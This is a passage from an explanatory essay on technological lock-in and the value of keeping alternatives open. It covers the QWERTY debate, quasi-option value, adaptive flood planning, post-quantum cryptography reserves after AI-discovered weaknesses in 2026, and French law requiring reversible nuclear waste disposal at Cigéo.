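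Their best-known target is the story of the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David presented QWERTY as the wrong standard, kept in place by a failure to coordinate. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, but few typewriters had it, so few people learned it, and manufacturers therefore had little reason to adopt it. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

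That claim came from a wartime US Navy test with a reported production gain of about 74 percent (Library of Congress, 2023). In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis say they searched several national libraries for the study before finding a copy at an organization in Vermont. In the study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 percent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent.

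However, the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half, so a fair comparison would put that gain at roughly 50 percent. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and one professor reported that Dvorak had run the test himself. The US government held another trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

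In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their criticism of the Navy's evidence is a strong reason to reject the ten-day claim. It doesn't prove that QWERTY is the best possible layout, but calling QWERTY a costly mistake would require better evidence.

Defenders of the lock-in theory have several replies. David has defined path dependence as a property of processes that depend on chance events and cannot simply be reversed. By this definition, the result need not be inferior. Arthur found that foresight can make lock-in worse, because buyers who expect one technology to win have a reason to choose it sooner. An owner's subsidies favor the technology with the richest backer, which may not be the best one. General Electric and Westinghouse subsidized early adopters much as Liebowitz and Margolis describe, but did so before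 anyone knew how the designs would compare at full scale.

Liebowitz and Margolis themselves accept that a later model by Cowan describes an avoidable failure. In that model, each trial of a technology teaches everyone something about its merits. Buyers have little reason to pay for trials that mostly benefit others, so the market may abandon a promising technology too early. A central planner could avoid this by funding more trials.

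### Why lock-in matters even if the technology is good

Liebowitz and Margolis do not count a choice as inefficient if it turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known. That is a reasonable way to judge the people who made the choice, but a hedge against ignorance is meant for these cases. Even when people cannot foresee a technology's flaws, they may be able to see how hard it will be to abandon.

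Suppose two technologies work equally well, and each has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would force a country to abandon it. Abandoning the first would cost 2 units and abandoning the second 10, so the first is worth 0.4 units more on average. Under ignorance nobody knows the chance of a flaw, but a cheaper exit has some value whenever that chance is above zero.

CFCs fit this argument well. For decades, a planner who waited for proof that they were inferior to other refrigerants would have had no reason to act. But the argument doesn't justify replacing every dominant technology. Switching is costly, and the replacement may have hidden flaws too.

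### Warning signs

Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He studied them in cases that included high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The history of nuclear power suggests some further signs:

| Warning sign | What a planner can check |
|---|---|
| Slow construction | Years from order to first use |
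| Large units and high capital cost | Money lost if the owner abandons one unit halfway through its life |
| Special infrastructure | What else users would have to replace in order to switch |
| Orders ahead of experience | Capacity on order compared with capacity that has run for several years |
| Disappearing rivals | How many teams, suppliers and training courses still work on alternatives |
| Experts with a stake | Who pays the experts, and whether the regulator also promotes the technology |
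| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Whether demand would still grow as forecast if nobody expanded supply |

None of these signs has a threshold beyond which switching becomes impossible, so it is more useful to track the trend. Each year, a planner could estimate the time and money needed to move a tenth of users to the best alternative. If both keep rising, lock-in is getting stronger.

### Ways to keep alternatives open, and their costs

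*Small units* let a country stop after a few without losing much, but they give up economies of scale. A common engineering rule of thumb is that a plant's cost rises with its size to the power of 0.6, so ten 100-megawatt units would cost about 2.5 times as much as one 1,000-megawatt unit. The real penalty may be much smaller. Gillespie and colleagues cite a government analysis of American reactors, which found that larger ones took so much longer to build that they cost more per unit of capacity, though they would have cost less if they had been built as quickly as smaller ones.

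Short lead times reduce the cost of a wrong forecast, as the electricity example showed. But options that are quick to build can cost more to run, as gas plants do when fuel is expensive. They can also take over a market quickly, so a planner who values fast construction still has to monitor the mix of technologies. In Britain, gas went from about 1 percent of electricity generation in 1990 to nearly 40 percent in 2000.

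*Open interfaces* are published standards that let users replace one part of a system and keep the rest. In *Typing Errors*, Liebowitz and Margolis note that people who moved from Microsoft's DOS operating system to Apple's Macintosh had to discard much of their hardware, whereas those who moved to Windows did not. Compatibility therefore makes switching cheaper. However, designers may have to give up some performance to fit a common standard, and all its users may share its flaws. The standard itself can also become locked in, as railway gauges did.

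*Funded alternatives* keep a rival technology in use, with operators and suppliers who could expand it if the main technology failed. This can be expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission's known spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972 came to about $12.7 billion in 2010 prices, and even that program built only one demonstration plant for each rival design. Much of the money will go to technologies that nobody needs in the end, and the companies that receive it will have a reason to lobby for more. A government can limit this by deciding at the start how many units it will fund, how long it will run them and what results would end its support.

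## Valuing delay and the ability to switch

Keeping alternatives open takes money or time, so a planner has to judge how much the freedom to choose later is worth. Economists can calculate this value for one kind of decision, where the step is irreversible and people learn something by waiting.

### What waiting to learn is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice of whether to develop a natural area when development cannot be undone. They found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will be too quick to build. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year.

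Suppose building a dam now would bring an immediate benefit of 1.5. Later it would bring either a further benefit of 4 or a loss of 6, with equal probability, and nobody could remove it. A planner who waits can still build the dam at the later stage, knowing by then which outcome to expect.

| | If the later outcome is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
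| Wait, then decide with the new information | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait, but decide on today's averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual calculation goes wrong in the last row. Waiting is worth 2, because a planner who waits will build the dam in the good case and not in the bad one. But an analyst who uses only the later stage's average value of −1 assumes that nobody would build the dam later, so waiting seems to be worth nothing and building now, at 0.5, looks better.

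The quasi-option value is the gain from being able to use the later information, in this case 2 − 0 = 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If B₁ is the later benefit with the project, B₀ is the later benefit without it, and E means the average, then:

quasi-option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

This is never negative, because a planner can always ignore information. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, used the averages anyway.

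Building now can still be best when the quasi-option value is positive. Without learning, the dam is worth building now if its immediate payoff is more than 1, but with learning the payoff has to be more than 3. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two thresholds.

Quasi-option value also differs from the most a planner should pay for the right to wait. In this example, a planner who must decide today can get 0.5 by building, and one who may wait can get 2, so the right to wait is worth 1.5. This is the value of postponement in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment. Fisher argued that quasi-option value equals it, but Mensink and Requate pointed out in 2005 that the two differ.

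### When waiting pays

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis stresses that waiting has value only when there is an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. The information must also become available without building the project. If only a working dam can reveal the damage, waiting is worth nothing and building now is better. A trial can help if the project is divisible. Building a tenth of it would be worth 0.05 on average, and completing the rest only after good news would add 1.8, for a total of 1.85.

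The information must also be accurate enough to justify waiting. Suppose a study predicts whether the dam will make a gain or a loss, and is right with probability *a*. Following its prediction is worth 5*a* − 3, which is more than the 0.5 from building now only if the study is right more than 70 percent of the time.

Delay is worthwhile only if the losses from waiting are small enough. The example already counts the 1.5 that the planner gives up by waiting, but the later gain may also shrink, perhaps because customers find another supplier. Waiting remains better only while the later gain is above 1. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, describes how delay can also mean missing a brief opportunity altogether.

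Finally, the step must be hard to undo. If the owner could remove the dam later for 2 and avoid the whole loss of 6, building now would be worth 2.5, more than waiting. Building now and waiting are worth the same when removal costs 3. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the choice depends on how the cost of undoing the step compares with the benefits lost by waiting.

Irreversibility can also have another meaning. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separates the value of keeping options open from the claim that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from losses that money can compensate for. Quasi-option value covers only the first. Someone who thinks no payment could make up for an extinction will object to including it in the table at all.

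### When both choices are hard to undo

In climate policy, acting and waiting both have lasting effects. If a country builds clean power plants and climate change turns out to be mild, it cannot recover most of the money. Waiting adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and much of it will stay there for centuries.

Suppose clean plants cost 3, and warming will prove either serious or harmless, with equal chance. Acting now costs 3 in both cases. A country that waits spends the 3 only if warming is serious, but then it also suffers damage *D* from the emissions in the meantime. Waiting therefore costs 1.5 + *D*/2 on average, and acting now is better if *D* is more than 3.

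If the country could sell unneeded plants for half their price, acting now would cost only 2.25 on average and would be the better choice once *D* exceeded 1.5. Making a precaution easier to undo strengthens the case for taking it early. The European Environment Agency's argument for accepting more false alarms depends on this.

In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) tested the claim that society should be more careful today because scientists will know more later. In their model, people consume a polluting good now and later, and the accumulated pollution causes harm of unknown size. Expecting to learn more about the harm has two opposite effects on how much people should pollute today. They can pollute more because they will be able to adjust their later consumption to what they learn, but polluting less would make it easier to act on bad news.

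Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. More expected learning justifies more precaution only if *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, exceeds twice *risk aversion*, the dislike of gambles. In a common formula for how much people value consumption, *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, where γ is a constant. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1.

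Doubling a person's consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one when γ = 1, and worth more to the poor person when γ is above 1. Climate economists commonly use values of 1 or higher, and for those values expecting to learn more later is not by itself a reason for extra precaution. A limit on undoing past pollution can still be a reason, so the case for early action has to rest on that limit and on the expected damage.

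### Deciding without probabilities

All these calculations use probabilities, which nobody has under ignorance. The dam example also assumes that people know what they might learn. They may learn little from waiting if nobody has listed the harm, especially if it appears only after the technology is widely used, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

A break-even test requires less information. Let *p* be the unknown chance of the bad outcome. Building now is worth 5.5 − 10*p* and waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*), so building now is better only if *p* is below 25 percent, which is the immediate payment of 1.5 divided by the loss of 6. The later gain of 4 does not affect this threshold because a planner who waits can still collect it. The planner can therefore use the test without knowing how large the future benefits will be.

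The loss is harder to estimate because the size of an unforeseen harm is unknown. Planners can start with the cost of withdrawing the technology, whatever the reason. This gives a minimum loss, so the break-even point based on it is, if anything, too favorable to building.

Adaptive plans go further by leaving some decisions open on purpose. The planner chooses a first step, lists what could follow it, and sets *trigger points*, measurements that prompt the next decision. A well-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal flooding. The plan is based on a sea-level rise of 90 centimeters by 2100 but includes measures for extreme water levels up to 2.7 meters higher.

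The agency did not have to decide how likely each rise was. It worked out how much extra water each measure could handle and how long the next one would take to build. The trigger is then:

trigger level = highest level the present defenses can handle − rate of rise × years needed to build the next ones

Suppose defenses can handle another 60 centimeters of sea-level rise and take 20 years to replace. If the sea rises 5 millimeters a year, work has to start after 50 centimeters. At 15 millimeters a year, it has to start after 30. Monitoring the rate therefore matters as much as monitoring the level.

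The agency reviews the plan regularly and tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defenses and how often operators close the Thames Barrier. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising defenses upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to decide the barrier's long-term future around 2040.

Keeping these choices open requires local authorities to reserve land for defenses that may never be built, and each later government to act when a trigger is reached. The method also suits rising seas better than most surprises, because people know what to measure and have decades of warning. No monitoring program in 1950 would have included the state of the ozone layer as a trigger for withdrawing CFCs. For that kind of surprise, planners need to have a replacement ready before anyone knows why they will need it.

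### Reserves in cryptography

Cryptographers have been preparing replacements of this kind. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets people check digital signatures. Most of it has relied on RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on "post-quantum" replacements in 2016 and finished the first standards in 2024.

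The main standard for key exchange, ML-KEM, relies on mathematical objects called structured lattices. In March 2025, NIST (2025) chose a reserve, HQC, which is valuable because it relies on error-correcting codes instead. NIST did not know of any serious flaw in ML-KEM, but its project head, Dustin Moody, said it was "essential to have a fallback".

HQC needs more computing power than ML-KEM, and NIST did not plan to finish standardizing it until 2027. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST still listed HQC as under development and planned no other reserve for key exchange. A reserve for signatures that does not use lattices is already finished, but its signatures take up 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for the main lattice standard.

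### What it takes to swap algorithms

A reserve is useful only if people can switch to it. Engineers call this ability cryptographic agility. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the cryptographic methods it supports, and the server picks one. To switch, engineers add the new method to both sides and make it the preferred choice. They eventually have to remove the old one, because an attacker may otherwise trick the two sides into using it.

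An organization first has to know where it uses cryptography. The National Security Agency (2026) advises making an inventory and buying equipment with spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. The hardest devices to switch are those whose chips permanently store the method for checking that their software is genuine. Some of these can never be updated, so their owners would have to replace the hardware.

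Agility also adds code, testing and opportunities for mistakes. Suppose preparing a system costs 1, and an emergency switch costs 2 with preparation and 10 without. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of needing to switch during the system's life is above 12.5 percent. MD5, SHA-1 and RC4 were all in wide use before researchers found serious weaknesses in them, so 12.5 percent is a low threshold for equipment that lasts 20 years.

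Switching cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. If a secret has to last *s* years and migration takes *m* years, migration has to begin *s* + *m* years before an attack becomes practical. For secrets that must last ten years, cutting migration from four years to six months reduces this lead time only from 14 years to 10.5. For secrets that must last one year, the same cut reduces it from five years to 1.5.

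A hybrid protects long-lived secrets better. It runs two key exchanges and combines the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both, even to read previously recorded traffic. This uses diversity from the start, and it requires extra computing and data on every connection.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

AI has made these choices more urgent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No production system was affected, so dropping HAWK would cause little disruption. As in the dam example, the problem was found before the irreversible step. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was still choosing its new ones.

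On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the family of lattices behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, found the attack far from practical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-KEM. But CIRG expects the attack to improve and asks standards bodies for more varied designs "even at some cost in efficiency".

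On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

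The post-quantum standards, rather than HQC, were therefore the reserve that mattered that day. NIST had developed them against quantum computers, but they also protect against these newly found weaknesses because they use different mathematics. The earlier project suggests that if NIST had started looking for replacements only in December 2026, finished standards might have been about eight years away. Instead, Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already supported ML-KEM. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

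Everyone else faces two opposed irreversible risks in deciding how fast to migrate. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and nobody can make those secrets safe again. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down. Organizations can reduce both risks by first migrating systems that hold long-lived secrets, then those whose data soon becomes worthless.

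The faster organizations move to quantum-resistant encryption, the more of the internet will depend on lattices before HQC, the reserve method, is ready. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the main lattice standards over the long run. That is a weak reason to delay, because the older methods have more pressing problems. It is a better reason to buy equipment with enough spare capacity to run HQC, since a device without that capacity could not use HQC even after NIST finishes the standard.

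## Writing reversibility into law for nuclear waste disposal

French law requires that later generations have some chance to take nuclear waste back out of a sealed repository, even though doing so could take decades. The requirement applies to Cigéo, a repository that the national radioactive waste agency, Andra, wants to build 500 meters below ground near the village of Bure in northeastern France.

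### Why a repository has to close

Deep geological disposal means placing waste in stable rock hundreds of meters down, filling the tunnels and leaving the waste there permanently. Cigéo is for high-level waste, mostly the residue of reprocessed reactor fuel, and for long-lived intermediate-level waste, such as metal parts from fuel assemblies. Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, an evaluation for the French Parliament, report that these two kinds make up 3 percent of the volume of France's radioactive waste and 99 percent of its radioactivity.

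At Bure, the main barrier is a layer of clay about 160 million years old. Water hardly moves through it, so most radioactive elements should decay before they can escape. Andra calculates that the highest yearly dose to an adult at the surface would come in about 710,000 years, at roughly 0.0005 millisieverts, compared with a legal limit of 1. The calculation does not rely on anyone looking after the site, which engineers call passive safety.

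While a repository is open, its safety depends on people to ventilate it, maintain the machinery, watch for fires and keep intruders out. Filling and sealing the tunnels ends that dependence, but it makes the waste harder to reach if an unforeseen flaw appears in the packages or the rock, or if someone invents a better treatment.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has a retrievability scale that divides this process into six stages:

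| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage, before disposal | Moving the packages |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell | Reversing the steps that put it there |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone of several cells | Digging out the access tunnels as well |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Building a new way down from the surface |
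| 6 | In a closed repository, after the packages have decayed | Mining the waste along with the rock around it |

With each stage, safety depends less on people, and retrieval becomes slower and more expensive. The scale ranks the stages but doesn't measure the differences between them. Those differences depend partly on the rock, because tunnels in salt or clay slowly squeeze shut, while tunnels in granite can stay open for a long time.

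### French law from 1991 to 2016

France built its first nuclear power plants without deciding what to do with their waste, and early plans to bury it met strong opposition. A law of December 1991 therefore required research into three options: separating the long-lived elements and converting them into shorter-lived ones, storing the waste for a long time at or near the surface, and burying it deep underground. The research on burial was to cover both reversible and irreversible disposal.

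In 2006 Parliament made deep disposal the reference solution for waste that cannot safely stay near the surface. It also allowed the government to authorize a repository only if disposal would be reversible for at least 100 years. But it left the meaning of "reversible" to a later law, which had to pass before any authorization.

That law came in July 2016. Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016) contains the definition, which is now in article L. 542-10-1 of the environmental code. Reversibility is the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. It has four parts:

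- **Progressive development.** Andra builds the repository in stages, so it can stop or apply what it has learned before the next one.
- **Adaptability.** Andra can change the design, for example if a new energy policy produces different waste.
- **Flexibility.** Operators can vary how they run the repository, such as the pace at which waste arrives. This is narrower than the usual meaning of being able to switch to another course.
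- **Retrievability.** Operators can take out packages that are already in place.

The definition is broad enough to include continuing as planned. Most of it concerns waste not yet placed underground, and retrievability is the only part that concerns waste already there.

Andra has to review how it is applying the principle at least every five years. It also has to update a master plan for operating the repository every five years, in consultation with the public. Operation starts with a pilot phase, during which every package must remain easy to retrieve and Andra must carry out retrieval tests. Amblard and Salmon give these approximate dates for the main steps:

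| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet set | Authorization to create the repository | The government, by decree |
| 2050 | First radioactive packages and start of the pilot phase | The nuclear safety authority |
| 2060 | Law on the conditions of reversibility, then full operation | Parliament, then the safety authority |
| 2080 | First high-level packages | Covered by the earlier authorization |
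| 2150 | Permanent closure | Parliament |

ANCCLI (2025), the national association of local nuclear information committees, points out that Cigéo is the only French nuclear installation whose continuation depends on a later decision by Parliament. This decision is a safeguard, but the 2016 law also removed another, the requirement that Parliament pass a law before the government authorizes the repository. Andra expects to have spent €9.7 billion on the initial construction by the time Parliament votes in about 2060.

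Parliament is waiting until 2060 to vote because its members will know far more about the repository by then. But the capital already sunk into the project will also make it harder to change course. On Amblard and Salmon's dates, the vote will come about 20 years before the first high-level packages go underground, so tests of retrieving the hottest waste will have to use substitutes.

The article also sets a minimum period of 100 years without stating when it begins. If the period began with a decree in 2027, it could end in 2127, only 47 years after the first high-level packages arrive. If it began when those packages arrive, it would last until at least 2180, after the planned closure. The authorizing decree therefore needs to specify the starting date.

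The article also requires waste to remain retrievable only for a period "consistent" with the plan for operating and closing the repository. A plan that sealed some cells early could meet this requirement while making their contents much harder to reach. The whole duty is subject to the protection of safety, health and the environment, so the safety authority could limit retrieval to protect workers.

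### What the duty changes in the design

At Cigéo, machines would push packages of high-level waste one behind another into narrow horizontal tubes more than 100 meters long. Packages of intermediate-level waste would go into large galleries. To retrieve packages, operators need enough space around each one to grip it, and the packages have to be standardized and strong enough to be moved again.

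The tubes make some packages much harder to reach than others. Suppose a tube holds 50 packages. Operators could take out the one nearest the entrance first, but they would have to remove all 50 to retrieve the innermost one. If the faulty package is equally likely to be anywhere in the tube, they would remove about 25 on average. Accurate records of where each package is can therefore matter as much as a good retrieval robot.

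The linings are the hardest part to guarantee. Clay slowly closes in around any opening. This seals cracks after the repository is closed, but until then the linings have to resist the pressure for more than 100 years. Andra opened its underground laboratory at Bure in 2000, so nobody has observed a lining there for even a third of that time. Monitoring has to detect any deformation of a cell while a robot can still fit inside.

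Metal parts also rust. Andra told members of Parliament who visited the laboratory in March 2026 that robots could clean rusted packages before gripping them. But steel that corrodes without oxygen gives off hydrogen, so the metal that helps keep a cell usable can add to the risk of an explosion.

In November 2025, the nuclear safety authority, called ASNR since a merger that year, found no obstacle to a decree authorizing the project. Its *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025) nevertheless required more evidence before operation begins, including on fires, explosions and the seals. Amblard and Salmon add that Andra must also resolve the issue of metal corrosion in the high-level cells. Andra's *Cigéo : toucher du doigt la réalité des alvéoles MA-VL* (2026) reports that the first demonstration cell for intermediate-level waste is under construction in the laboratory.

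In March 2026 the government set Cigéo's reference cost at €33.36 billion, up from €25 billion in 2016. Taxes bring the total to about €37 billion. A director at Orano, the company that reprocesses the fuel, told Amblard and Salmon that the increase was only 15 percent after inflation. These totals do not show how much reversibility adds to the cost. Thicker linings and extra clearance are part of the construction, so separating their cost would require comparing Cigéo with a repository designed without them.

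### The constitutional ruling and the 2026 inquiry

Environmental groups argued in court that 100 years of reversibility was too short. They said the waste would remain dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so the law deprived later generations of a choice while leaving them with possible damage to their water. The case arose from a challenge to a 2022 decree declaring Cigéo to be of public utility, according to Soulier Avocats' *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution*.

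Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) accepted part of the argument. France's Constitutional Council held that when lawmakers adopt measures that could do serious and lasting environmental harm, they must not compromise future generations' ability to meet their own needs and must preserve their freedom of choice. The council agreed that burying the waste could cause such harm.

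The council nevertheless upheld the law, citing the 100-year minimum, the pilot phase, the public consultation and Parliament's control over closure. It declined to consider whether another method would have been better, because deep disposal was not "manifestly inappropriate" given present scientific knowledge. The ruling gives constitutional weight to future freedom of choice but does not require the choice to stay open forever. Because the council relied on the safeguards as a group, a later law that removed several of them could face a new challenge.

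A public inquiry followed from May 18 to July 16, 2026, and received 3,166 contributions. The national committee on nuclear transparency had recommended a nationwide inquiry, but the government kept it local. The committee also regretted that the government brought the date forward without consulting the people involved.

nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026) reports that the five commissioners gave a favorable opinion in August. Their first reservation called for stronger parliamentary control of the pilot phase, especially of how long it lasts and how much of the site it covers. The second concerned the reviews of reversibility. They thought that Andra could resolve the remaining gaps during the pilot phase.

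The first reservation addresses a weakness, since a pilot with no limit on its size or duration could become the full repository before Parliament votes. Amblard and Salmon recommend another parliamentary evaluation in about 2040, before any radioactive waste goes underground. That would leave time to change the retrieval arrangements, though it would not give Parliament a vote on whether to proceed.

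The favorable opinion does not authorize construction of the repository, as Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) notes. As of early December 2026, there was no report that the government had issued the authorizing decree.

### Rules in other countries

Countries that have chosen deep disposal differ widely in how much retrieval they require:

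| Country | Legal requirement | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| France | Reversibility, including retrieval | At least 100 years |
| Switzerland | Retrieval without undue effort | Until closure |
| Germany | Retrieval during operation, then the possibility of recovery | 500 years after closure |
| United States | A design that allows retrieval | Normally until 50 years after the first waste goes in |
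| Finland | No specific duty to keep waste retrievable | – |
| Sweden | No duty, but the operator must assess how any aids to retrieval affect safety | – |

A 1999 government decision in Finland required that canisters stay retrievable, but the decree that replaced it in 2008 dropped this requirement. On October 22, 2026, Finland licensed the operation of its spent fuel repository, almost five years after the operator applied. Andra's *Finlande : l’autorisation d'exploiter le stockage géologique profond, une première mondiale* (2026) describes the licence as a world first.

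The Finnish and Swedish designs use copper canisters in granite, surrounded by clay that swells when wet. Operators fill each tunnel soon after placing the canisters, so the waste moves quickly from stage 2 to stage 3 or 4. But the canisters are designed to last at least 100,000 years, so they might still be intact long after packages in a repository with a stronger legal duty had decayed. Swedish engineers have also tested freeing a canister by washing away the swollen clay with salt water.

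Switzerland combines retrieval with monitoring. Operators must place a small, representative part of the waste in a separate pilot repository and monitor how it behaves. After a monitoring period, the government can order closure. The pilot repository gives later decision-makers evidence from real waste without requiring them to keep every tunnel open.

Germany's rule lasts longest, extending to stage 5, after the repository has closed. During operation, the design must allow planned retrieval. After closure, the containers must stay sound enough to be recovered in an emergency, though Germany accepts that this would require a major mining project.

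The American rule also covers retrieval for economic reasons, because spent fuel contains material that someone might want to use. The rule has had little practical effect because the government stopped funding the planned repository at Yucca Mountain more than a decade ago.

The rock, the containers and the tunnel filling determine how easily people can retrieve the waste. The law mainly determines whether an operator has to prepare for retrieval and who can demand it, so a longer legal period for retrieval does not necessarily make it easier.

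### Retrieval at Asse II and Stocamine

Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 drums and other containers of low- and intermediate-level waste in Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony, Germany. Nobody expected to take the waste out again. Workers stacked some of the drums and tipped others down slopes with loaders, then covered many of them with salt.

Since 1988, operators have recorded salt water flowing into the mine from the surrounding rock, at about 12 cubic meters a day for much of that time. The mine is also losing stability because earlier miners dug many chambers close to the edge of the salt. In 2010 the responsible federal agency compared leaving the waste in place, moving it deeper and retrieving it. It preferred retrieval because that was the only option for which it expected it could demonstrate long-term safety.

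In 2013 the German parliament ordered that the waste be retrieved before closure, unless retrieval would pose an unacceptable danger to workers or the public. The operator's 2020 plan scheduled retrieval to start in 2033, 55 years after the last drum arrived. The operator estimated that the preparations alone, including a new shaft and buildings to treat and store the waste, would cost about €3.35 billion. The original 47,000 cubic meters of waste could grow to about 200,000 once workers package it with contaminated salt, and Germany still has no final site for it.

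Asse II shows that a country can decide to retrieve waste that was stored without plans for retrieval, but not yet that it can succeed. The cost is also a poor guide to the cost of retrieving waste from a modern repository, where intact packages and good records would make much of the work unnecessary.

Stocamine, an underground store for toxic, non-radioactive waste, is closer to the French legal promise of reversibility. It opened in 1999 in a potash mine in Alsace, and the storage had to be reversible. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) notes that an early French reversibility condition covered any hazardous waste stored deep underground, not just radioactive waste.

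The operator accepted prohibited waste and inspected some deliveries poorly. A fire in 2002 ended deliveries after less than four years, by which time about 44,000 tonnes were underground. Amblard and Salmon attribute the failure of reversibility to unreliable records, decaying containers and galleries that were closing in. They add that some of those involved misled the public by suggesting the storage was temporary.

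Between 2014 and 2017, workers removed about 2,300 tonnes of waste, mainly waste containing mercury. This was about 5 percent of all the waste but held most of the mercury. The state later decided to seal in the rest permanently. In 2024, France's highest administrative court allowed the work to proceed despite objections that the waste could pollute Alsace's groundwater.

Amblard and Salmon conclude that Cigéo repeats none of Stocamine's mistakes. (Amblard's employment contract with the reactor company Framatome is suspended while Amblard serves in Parliament.) Cigéo is a purpose-built site in unmined clay, and Andra plans to inspect every package on arrival. These are substantial improvements, but clay closes in on tunnels too, so retrieval will depend on linings and machines that have not yet been proven over a century.

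### Does reversibility make disposal less safe?

One danger of keeping a repository open is fire. About 18 percent of Cigéo's planned inventory is waste mixed with bitumen, which burns. Andra expects this risk to end after closure, when there will be no oxygen to feed a fire. Some intermediate-level packages also give off hydrogen, so operators have to ventilate the cells that hold them. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository for military waste, a truck caught fire in February 2014 and a badly packed drum burst nine days later. The site did not reopen for waste until January 2017.

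A society could also abandon an open repository because of war or economic collapse. In that case, unfilled tunnels could provide a path for water. Andra has agreed to study what would happen if people abandoned Cigéo while it was operating, and whether it could be closed early to limit the harm.

Workers could drop packages or expose themselves to radiation while retrieving waste. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of France's national waste evaluation commission, told Parliament that every decision to retrieve would therefore need a justification. Andra likewise argues that retrieval should bring some advantage over leaving the waste in place. Amblard and Salmon acknowledge that some people will see this requirement as contrary to the spirit of the law.

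The best reply is that operators can close the repository one section at a time. Suppose keeping a section open for another year costs €50 million and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €2 billion accident. Suppose also that sealing it would add €5 billion to the cost of any later retrieval. Keeping it open then costs €52 million a year on average, which is worthwhile only if the chance that someone will need the waste back that year exceeds about 1 percent.

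These figures are invented, but the comparison shows why the same rule need not apply everywhere. Operators might seal a section of well-understood waste early and keep a newer kind accessible for longer. The five-yearly reviews would be a sensible time to make that choice, if they took place before the sealing.

### Do later generations get a choice or a burden?

Retrieval grows harder over time, while people learn more about how the repository behaves. It can also take decades. If operators started filling Cigéo at a steady rate in 2050, then decided in 2100 to remove everything and could work only as fast as they had filled it, they would finish in 2150. The linings and machines must therefore last well beyond the last date for deciding to retrieve the waste.

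Better robots may reduce the time and danger of retrieving waste, but a future government cannot count on them. It would also need a store on the surface, without which it could not retrieve the waste even if it had the legal right and the equipment. ANCCLI's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025) recommends that the first review, planned for about 2028, examine the cost of retrieving packages from different positions and what would happen to any waste that Cigéo could not take back.

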